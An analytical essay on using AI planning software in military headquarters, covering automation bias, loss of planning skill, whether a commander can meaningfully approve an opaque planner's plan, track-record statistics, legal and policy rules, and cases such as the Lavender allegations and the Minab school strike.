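A commander can decide first and then look at the AI's advice, compare the two answers, and examine where they disagree. In the aircraft surveys, everyone answered before seeing the advice, and the West Point cadets followed wrong advice in an estimated 8% of cases. Because no group saw the advice first, the surveys cannot show how much the order contributed. Participants in *Beyond Accuracy* also gave an initial answer, but their success in beating the AI depended on how informative its confidence was, so deciding first does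 not guarantee that a commander and a machine together will do better than either alone.

Planning by hand first also gives up most of the software's speed if a staff needs 19 minutes for a plan and the software needs less than one. A commander could instead write down only the main decisions, such as which bridges to use, where to put the main effort and what would make the attack fail. For a river crossing like TigerClaw, that might take five minutes. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a short sketch protects officers as well as a full plan would.

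In another arrangement, the software makes no recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", which helps people rule out unlikely options or think of new ones, then supplies evidence for and against whichever option they want to examine. A commander considering the northern bridge would ask what supports and what contradicts the idea that the enemy guards it lightly.

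Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system on a measure called weight of evidence, which compares how probable an observation is if an idea is true and if it is false. Suppose drones see few vehicles at the northern bridge, which happens 60% of the time when the guard is light and 20% when it is strong. The sighting is three times as probable under a light guard, so it counts in favour of one. Heavy radio traffic might occur 10% of the time with a light guard and 40% with a strong one, which makes it four times as probable under a strong guard. If the two observations are independent given the guard's strength, together they are three-quarters as probable under a light guard as under a strong one, which is slight evidence against a light guard. The display shows both observations, so an officer who suspects that the radio traffic comes from decoys can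 discount it and see the balance change.

In experiments, people who used this system decided more accurately than those who got a recommendation or only an explanation. They also relied on the machine less. However, underreliance was slightly more common than with a recommendation.

A second test was less favourable. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) added written descriptions and showed participants the evidence only when they asked for it. They made little use of the evidence, and their decisions did not improve significantly. The two tests may have had different results because asking takes effort. People may not bother to ask for counter-evidence, and a tired officer with a favourite plan has even less reason to ask.

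The method suits a question with few possible answers, such as where the enemy's reserves are, better than it suits drafting a plan. TigerClaw, for example, offers far too many ways of dividing the ground force for a commander to ask about each. Somebody or something has to choose the few options that the commander considers, and if the planner chooses them, its selection works much like a recommendation.

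The roles can also be reversed, with the staff writing the plan and the machine checking it for flaws. The machine might flag that a company will run out of fuel before it reaches Lion, or that two units need the same bridge at the same hour. Officers keep planning, and a false alarm wastes only the time needed to check it. But the machine has to be very good at finding flaws for the pair to beat the machine planner alone. If the staff's own plans are viable 60% of the time and the planner's 90%, the machine would have to find the flaw, and the staff repair it, in more than three-quarters of the staff's bad plans.

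Current models may not be good enough to find the errors in a commander's plan, since even the best of them usually missed the first mistake in other AI agents' failed runs. Those runs were software and computer tasks, though, and military planning errors such as a route over a missing bridge or an impossible fuel figure may be easier to find. No armed force seems to have published a trial of whether machine criticism improves its officers' plans.

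Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that many pairs in their first review did badly because the person and the AI each worked out a complete answer instead of dividing the work. Only three of the 106 experiments gave each partner separate parts in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but it came from only four comparisons and could easily have been chance. The association in the 2026 update is stronger evidence that division helps, although dividing the work may not have caused the gains.

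In a headquarters, the software might calculate routes, timings and fuel, while the commander decides how many losses the objective is worth and the intelligence staff estimates the enemy's reaction. The work would have to be divided according to the measured strengths of people and machines. In the Air Force's second sprint, one sergeant found that he automatically thought of aircraft when a space sensor might have done the job with less risk. It made sense there for the machine to generate unfamiliar options and for people to check them against the weather.

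### Whether staffs forget how to plan

All these arrangements need people who can still judge a plan. War on the Rocks warns that officers who always plan with software may no longer be able to plan by hand when the connection drops or the data become unreliable. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that commanders who habitually defer to software lose, or never acquire, the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly, which the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*. The paper's reasoning is that this ability develops through repeated independent judgement.

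Loss of skill would do harm even while the network was working. If the share of the staff's own plans that were viable fell from 60% to 40% in the invented headquarters, the more careful of the two commanders would end up with a viable plan 89.3% of the time instead of 91.2%. That is worse than the planner alone, and it would happen without the commander making any more mistaken vetoes. An enemy who can jam the network will choose when it fails, and the headquarters would then have only the staff's own plans, 40% of them viable.

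These essays offer arguments, not measurements. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted 60% to 80% of automated recommendations even when the recommendations were wrong. That is far above the cadets' 8%, but it measures deference at one moment rather than loss of skill over time. Tong's review lists cumulative loss of skill among the reasons pairs do badly, but most of the experiments it draws on were too short to detect it.

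Vaccaro and colleagues say that their estimates do not cover learning or the retention of skills, but they cite two studies of these effects. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chat version did much better during practice, but once they lost access they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

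Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite among customer-support workers whose AI assistant suggested replies. When the software broke down, workers who had used it still performed better than they had before they started using it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

An AI planner that produces a finished course of action is more like the chat version than the hints, so the students' result is the more worrying one for a staff. But the students were learning a skill from scratch, while experienced officers already have it. The chess grandmasters were experts, and they improved after studying a machine's choices. The danger is therefore probably greatest for junior officers who have never planned a crossing by hand.

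This complicates the War on the Rocks proposal for smaller staffs, which would cut the people who produce information and keep the experienced ones who can challenge it. Experienced planners once collected reports and drafted options as junior officers, so if software does that work, an army will need another way to train their successors.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat recommend that commanders write out their reasoning, that staffs practise challenging the machine, and that headquarters keep a way to plan without it. War on the Rocks proposes converting one headquarters into a testbed. Such a trial could compare two staffs over a year, one that always starts from the software's draft and one that plans every fourth exercise by hand. At the end, both would plan an unfamiliar operation with the software switched off, and judges would rate the plans without knowing which staff wrote which. Both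 staffs would also need a score from before the software arrived, which an army can collect only while its officers still plan by hand.

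## Approving a plan one cannot check

Even if an army's staffs lose the habit of planning by hand, a commander will still have to sign the software's plans. In September 2026, witnesses before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives questioned how much such approval means. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, according to Military Times.

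The witnesses were talking mainly about targets, but their worry also applies to courses of action. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. A commander who approves a plan responsibly has grounds for thinking it sound.
2. Those grounds are either the system's reasons for the plan or the system's record.
3. An opaque planner gives no reasons that the commander can use.
4. A plan for a new situation has no record.

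If all four are true, a commander who approves an opaque planner's plan for a new situation has no grounds for doing so and would have approved a bad plan just as readily. The plan may still be excellent, but the approval is not evidence that it is, and may mislead people outside the headquarters into thinking somebody checked it.

### How strong the grounds have to be

A commander can responsibly approve a plan without being certain it is right. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg judged the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose retreating troops had devastated the far north of Norway because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. The judges found that, in hindsight, the destruction had not been militarily necessary. They acquitted him on that charge, though not on others, because he could honestly have thought it necessary given the situation as it appeared to him at the time.

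A commander also has to compare a plan with the alternatives, which include waiting. If the flooded town runs out of water at midnight, the relief convoy's commander can accept the planner's route on fairly weak evidence, because refusing it would also put people at risk. A strike on a building full of people needs much stronger evidence, since nobody can undo it and the commander can often wait a day without losing the target.

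Approval without grounds can still fix who is answerable for a plan, but it does nothing to prevent harm. Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues summarise it, lists responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership as the five elements of command. A commander who signs without grounds remains responsible and accountable, and so can be blamed afterwards, but has hardly made a decision.

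### Checking the plan instead of the planner

A commander can also examine the plan itself, so the weakest premise is that grounds for approving a plan must come from the system's reasons or its record. Some problems, such as sudokus, are hard to solve but easy to check. Without knowing how the planner found the plan, an officer can confirm that each unit has enough fuel for its route, that no two columns need the same bridge at the same time, and that enough bridges survive for the brigade that follows. Such checks cover nearly everything that matters about the convoy's route, but less of the TigerClaw attack, because its success depends on how the enemy reacts.

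People cannot check an enemy's intent directly, but they can look for signs that would be present if their guess were right. Pfaff opens *Fighting with Data* with an imagined operations centre where software flags a group of armoured vehicles as oddly dispersed. The soldiers suspect either a feint or a screen for something valuable, such as air defences, so they search for the radio signals and supply vehicles that each explanation would lead them to expect.

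The commander can also approve a plan in stages. With the invented figures for the five steps of the TigerClaw crossing, the whole plan had a 52% chance of success. Suppose the commander at first approves only the reconnaissance and the air attack, and keeps the armour on the west bank until the enemy's positions are known, the bridge is confirmed and the guns are silent. In about 23 of 100 attempts, one of these conditions fails and the armour stays. In the other 77, the armour crosses and the force takes Lion 68% of the time. The force still succeeds in 52 attempts, but only 25 of the 48 failures now happen after the armour has been committed. However, a pause on the west bank gives the enemy time, and some attacks depend on doing everything at once.

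### Whether commanders need the reasons

An opaque planner can still give usable reasons. Its explanation may not reflect the real reason for the plan, but the commander can check any facts in it, such as the weight limit on the convoy's bridge.

Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, objects more radically that a system's reasons matter much less in battle than most people claim. Explanations mainly help the engineers who build a system or look for the cause of a fault. During a fight, a short explanation leaves out many of the subtle factors behind a decision, and a full one takes too long to read. Explanations may also mislead. Wood repeats Cynthia Rudin's example of an image classifier whose heat map for "Siberian husky" looked much like its heat map for "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog. Explanations could even make an army careless, if officers came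 to think that anyone could run a system that explains itself, or if explainability became a formality before deployment.

Wood would rely on familiarity instead, and compares an opaque system to an assault dog. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with it knows when it will behave and when it might not, and can predict it better than a psychologist who understands dogs in general. Wood can distinguish at least six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, and doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same. He therefore wants dedicated handlers who work with one system from its training to its deployment.

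Wood writes about autonomous weapons, where a decision may take seconds, but a staff with a night to prepare a river crossing has time to read a paragraph and telephone an engineer. Familiarity also depends on feedback. A handler sees the dog act hundreds of times and usually learns at once whether it was right, while a division may carry out only a few large attacks in a war. The supplier may also change the planner's model without changing its name, whereas a handler keeps working with the same dog.

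A dog handler mostly needs to predict what the dog will do, but a commander who can predict what the planner will recommend must still judge how the enemy will respond. Wood's view therefore suits planners that staffs use every day for similar tasks with results within hours, such as choosing convoy routes. It is much less convincing for a plan of attack.

Wood's main historical example, Iran Air Flight 655, is also doubtful. Quoting another author, he blames the disaster partly on overconfidence in the Vincennes's combat system, but the crew had misread correct data.

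### What 300 successes prove

Pfaff cites the philosopher Juan Durán as a defender of relying on track records. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing a computer's result if the process behind it yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow that process. They call this view computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from testing the software, checking that its results survive changes in the assumptions, its history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

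Suppose the convoy planner has recommended 300 routes and every convoy has got through. If each route had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

After 300 routes without a failure, the planner may still fail once in 100 routes. By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if it would make a record this good less than 5% likely, and a rate of 1% is right at that limit. The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the number of trials without a failure, so the planner would need about 3,000 successes in a row to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

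A headquarters that sent out one convoy a week would need almost six years to collect 300 results. Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on the task. A relief organisation might consider losing one convoy in 100 a good result. A targeting system that produced 50 recommendations a day with the same failure rate would make a mistake every two days on average.

The calculation also assumes that the 300 routes are comparable with today's. Suppose today's convoy has to cross mountains after a flood. The same record then supports very different conclusions:

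| Routes counted as comparable | Successes without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| All routes | 300 | 1% |
| Mountain routes | 20 | 14% |
| Mountain routes after a flood | 3 | 63% |

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The routes in the last row are most like today's, but there are so few that they provide almost no evidence. The 300 routes in the first row provide more, but mostly about valleys in dry weather.

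To choose between the rows, the staff has to know what makes a convoy fail. It can ignore the colour of the trucks, which has no effect on a landslide, but it can't ignore the flood. A commander therefore cannot rely on a record alone, because knowing which past cases are relevant takes some understanding of causes.

The planner's record can also be weaker evidence than the staff realize. If the 300 successes came from one simulator, they all share its errors. If the supplier has since updated the planner, the record describes the old version. The staff can run the new version on the same 300 problems in an afternoon, but where it recommends a different road, nobody knows whether a convoy would have got through.

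A plan for a new situation has no track record, but the planner does, and so do some parts of the plan. Nobody has crossed this river against this enemy before, but armies have thousands of records of how fast trucks drive at night and how often a given vehicle breaks down. They have no record of the plan's parts in combination, and above all none of how the enemy will respond to that combination.

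### When a good plan fails

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, accepts past performance as a basis for trusting software that identifies vehicles, because operators can in principle check afterward whether the vehicle was a tank. He does not think this works for plans, because the best available plan may still fail and a plan based on spurious correlations may succeed.

The outcome of one battle is weak evidence of whether a plan was sound. In a hypothetical case, sound plans succeed 70% of the time and unsound ones 40%, and before the battle the commander thinks the planner's proposal is equally likely to be either. Success raises the chance that the plan was sound from 50% to 64%, and failure lowers it to 33%.

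The objection is weaker when a planner has a long record. In 100 comparable battles, a planner that always proposed sound plans would win about 70 and one that always proposed unsound plans about 40, and luck would hardly ever hide a gap that large. A reliabilist can therefore accept Pfaff's point about single plans and ask for a longer record. But armies rarely fight 100 comparable battles, and a planner that happened to get the easier ones would look better than it was.

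An AI planner's good record can also make staff review its plans less carefully. Pfaff draws on work by John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. If a mediocre planner produces ten bad plans in 100 and an alert staff catches eight, two go ahead. If a better planner produces only three but the staff has stopped checking, all three go ahead.

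Some officers would instead trust a plan because it agrees with their own experience. Pfaff warns in his monograph that this can reinforce their existing biases. He prefers to judge how well people, software and data together fit their surroundings. After each round of decisions, the staff would ask whether the system presented the relevant information clearly, whether it helped people form plausible explanations that suited the situation, and whether feedback led to better decisions the next time. Pfaff compares this to a predator trusting its senses, which don't have to be right in every chase as long as the animal catches enough prey to survive.

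This approach would probably catch some problems that a success rate does not show, such as a planner whose information about the enemy becomes slightly more outdated each day. It suits decisions that a force makes often and can correct, like where to patrol. It helps less with a strike on the wrong building, because the harm to the people inside cannot be undone. It also gives the commander no clear point at which to refuse a plan.

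### Relying on people one cannot check

Commanders have long approved plans that rest on advice they couldn't check. In June 1944, General Dwight Eisenhower launched the Normandy landings after his chief meteorologist, James Stagg, forecast a short break in the storms. Eisenhower could not have made the forecast himself, Stagg's forecasting teams had disagreed with each other, and forecasts for more than a day or two ahead were unreliable at the time. Few people would say this made Eisenhower's approval meaningless.

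Eisenhower had other reasons to trust Stagg. He had heard Stagg's forecasts in the weeks before and could question him face to face. Stagg had also just advised him to postpone the landings by a day, so Eisenhower knew that Stagg would advise against landing in bad weather.

Commanders often rely on advisers whose reasoning they can't follow, so an argument that called every such approval empty would condemn much of ordinary command. That doesn't prove that AI planners deserve the same reliance. An engineer who misjudges a bridge strands one convoy, while an AI planner that misreads every bridge of a certain type will misdirect every headquarters that uses it. According to Hepworth and colleagues, Australian doctrine ties trust to competence in the assigned task. Officers know not to ask a doctor about bridges, but a language model answers medical and engineering questions with equal fluency.

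A headquarters that cannot check a plan can partly compensate by testing the software beforehand, provided that some of the test problems have no workable solution. If the staff asks for a river crossing with no fuel and no bridges and the planner still returns a confident plan, its plan for the real crossing is little evidence that the crossing can work. A planner that reports when it can find no workable plan gives the commander some of what Eisenhower got from his meteorologist James Stagg, who forecast that the weather would be too bad to land on 5 June 1944.

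### What the rules ask of the person who approves

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military. The duty is the same whether an officer or a program proposed the target. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its doctrine also calls for feasible precautions.

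American policy on human judgement mainly concerns weapons. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's summary, people who authorise or operate such weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a planning system that only drafts courses of action seems to fall outside it.

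The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. In mid-September, near the end of the 90 days, Military Times was still describing the 2023 text.

A Senate version of the annual defence bill applies more directly to planners. It would bar the armed forces from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. NOTUS notes that the text does not specify what that judgement would look like. The full Senate had not yet taken up the bill when NOTUS reported on it in June.

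The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes the document, which Bloomberg reviewed. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it.

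With such systems, a person approves by not objecting. An officer who is distracted or responsible for too many screens would approve everything. The doctrine acknowledges that AI-assisted decisions require unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

NATO's six principles for responsible AI, adopted in 2021, apply to any military use of AI, including AI planners. They are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. An alliance that follows them has to ask for both a system's reasons and its record, at least in general terms. Systems must be "appropriately understandable", and people remain responsible for their use.

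The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, expressly covers decision-support systems. The signatories agree to train the people who use or approve these systems so that they understand what the systems can and cannot do, make judgements suited to the context, and are less prone to automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding. An officer could also understand a system in this general way and still have no grounds for approving a particular plan.

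The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) goes furthest, though its formal 2021 position is about weapons. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It has also argued that combatants must make the legal judgements about an attack themselves and may use software only as an aid.

Diplomats have struggled to agree on a term for what people must contribute. Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons has replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". All of these texts rely on adjectives such as appropriate, sufficient or meaningful. Such words can apply to both a convoy and an air strike, which no single number of minutes or tests would suit, but they make it hard to show after something goes wrong that an approval fell short. An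 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, offers units five draft procedures because formal doctrine has yet to supply them.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known allegations that officers approved a machine's recommendations with little checking come from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that marked people as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. They said they knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

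The Israeli military rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, denied that it was a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the figure of 20 seconds. Even if the figure is accurate, it covers only the last step. A quick final look does little harm if other analysts have already spent hours on the case, but no published records show whether they had.

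What the reviewers checked matters as much as how long they took. Suppose the software marks 100 people, ten of them wrongly, and two of those ten are women. Checking only the target's sex would catch those two and leave eight mistakes among 98 people, lowering the error rate only from 10% to about 8%. The officers told +972 that some of the people marked by mistake were using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If so, asking how long each person had had the phone would probably have caught more errors in the same 20 seconds.

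Shereshevsky's study of strike approvals found no evidence of automation bias, and he worries more about correct approvals than mistaken ones. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find enough targets. He and Yuval Shany argue that software which produces lawful targets much faster removes the shortage of targets, so destruction could grow enormously even if every strike were lawful. One of their proposals is to presume that a strike prepared with such software is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky presents the argument as theory, not as a finding. If he is right, a commander with good grounds for believing that a target is genuine must still judge whether the attack is worth making.

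### The war with Iran

American and Israeli forces began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The American forces used Maven and Anthropic's models, but neither the Pentagon's account of Maven nor Bloomberg's report on the models shows how long officers spent on each recommendation or how many they rejected. At the September hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked to what extent the Pentagon was even checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

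On the first day, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the site had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

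On 12 March, more than 120 Democratic members of the House asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had helped to identify the school as a target. US military investigators said that American forces had probably carried out the strike, but by mid-September the Pentagon had not released their findings. No inquiry has publicly established whether AI played a part.

Some targeting experts think more automation could help prevent such errors. Bloomberg mentions automatically comparing each target with public sources such as Google Maps and referring anything odd to a person. Reuters found that the school had its own website, so such a check might have flagged the school, whether software or people had chosen the target.

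Feldstein warned the hearing against blaming AI for every problem, because software works within limits that commanders set, including how much civilian harm they will accept. Mysyshyn said that AI would not correct a rule that treated people as lawful targets because of demographic traits. But she also said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation, and that in Ukraine AI had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes.

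The commission opened the hearing with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. Two young men were firing a machine gun from a car, and the American squad leader, Nick Ellison, could have ordered his soldiers to shoot. He made eye contact with one of the men, saw panic and told them to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had only moments, but he could directly see evidence of whether the men were a threat. An officer who approves a strike from a screen has to rely on what the system displays.

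The witnesses' proposals would mostly improve the record. Mysyshyn wants tests that include realistic time pressure and measure whether operators can interrupt a system. Feldstein wants the Pentagon to check after operations whether AI-assisted systems identified the intended targets. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA wants the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties to cover AI's role, which the law does not currently require. Joseph Chapa, the former officer, cautioned that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a complex system arrived at a recommendation.

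The Pentagon has been losing some of the means to do this. In May, its inspector general found that staff working on civilian harm had left or moved to other jobs, that funding for a platform to manage the data had ended, and that a senior steering committee no longer met. In October, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in using their system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment.

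Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the department's responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the others. If nobody monitors a planning system after deployment, it can produce thousands of plans without building a track record that the next commander can rely on.
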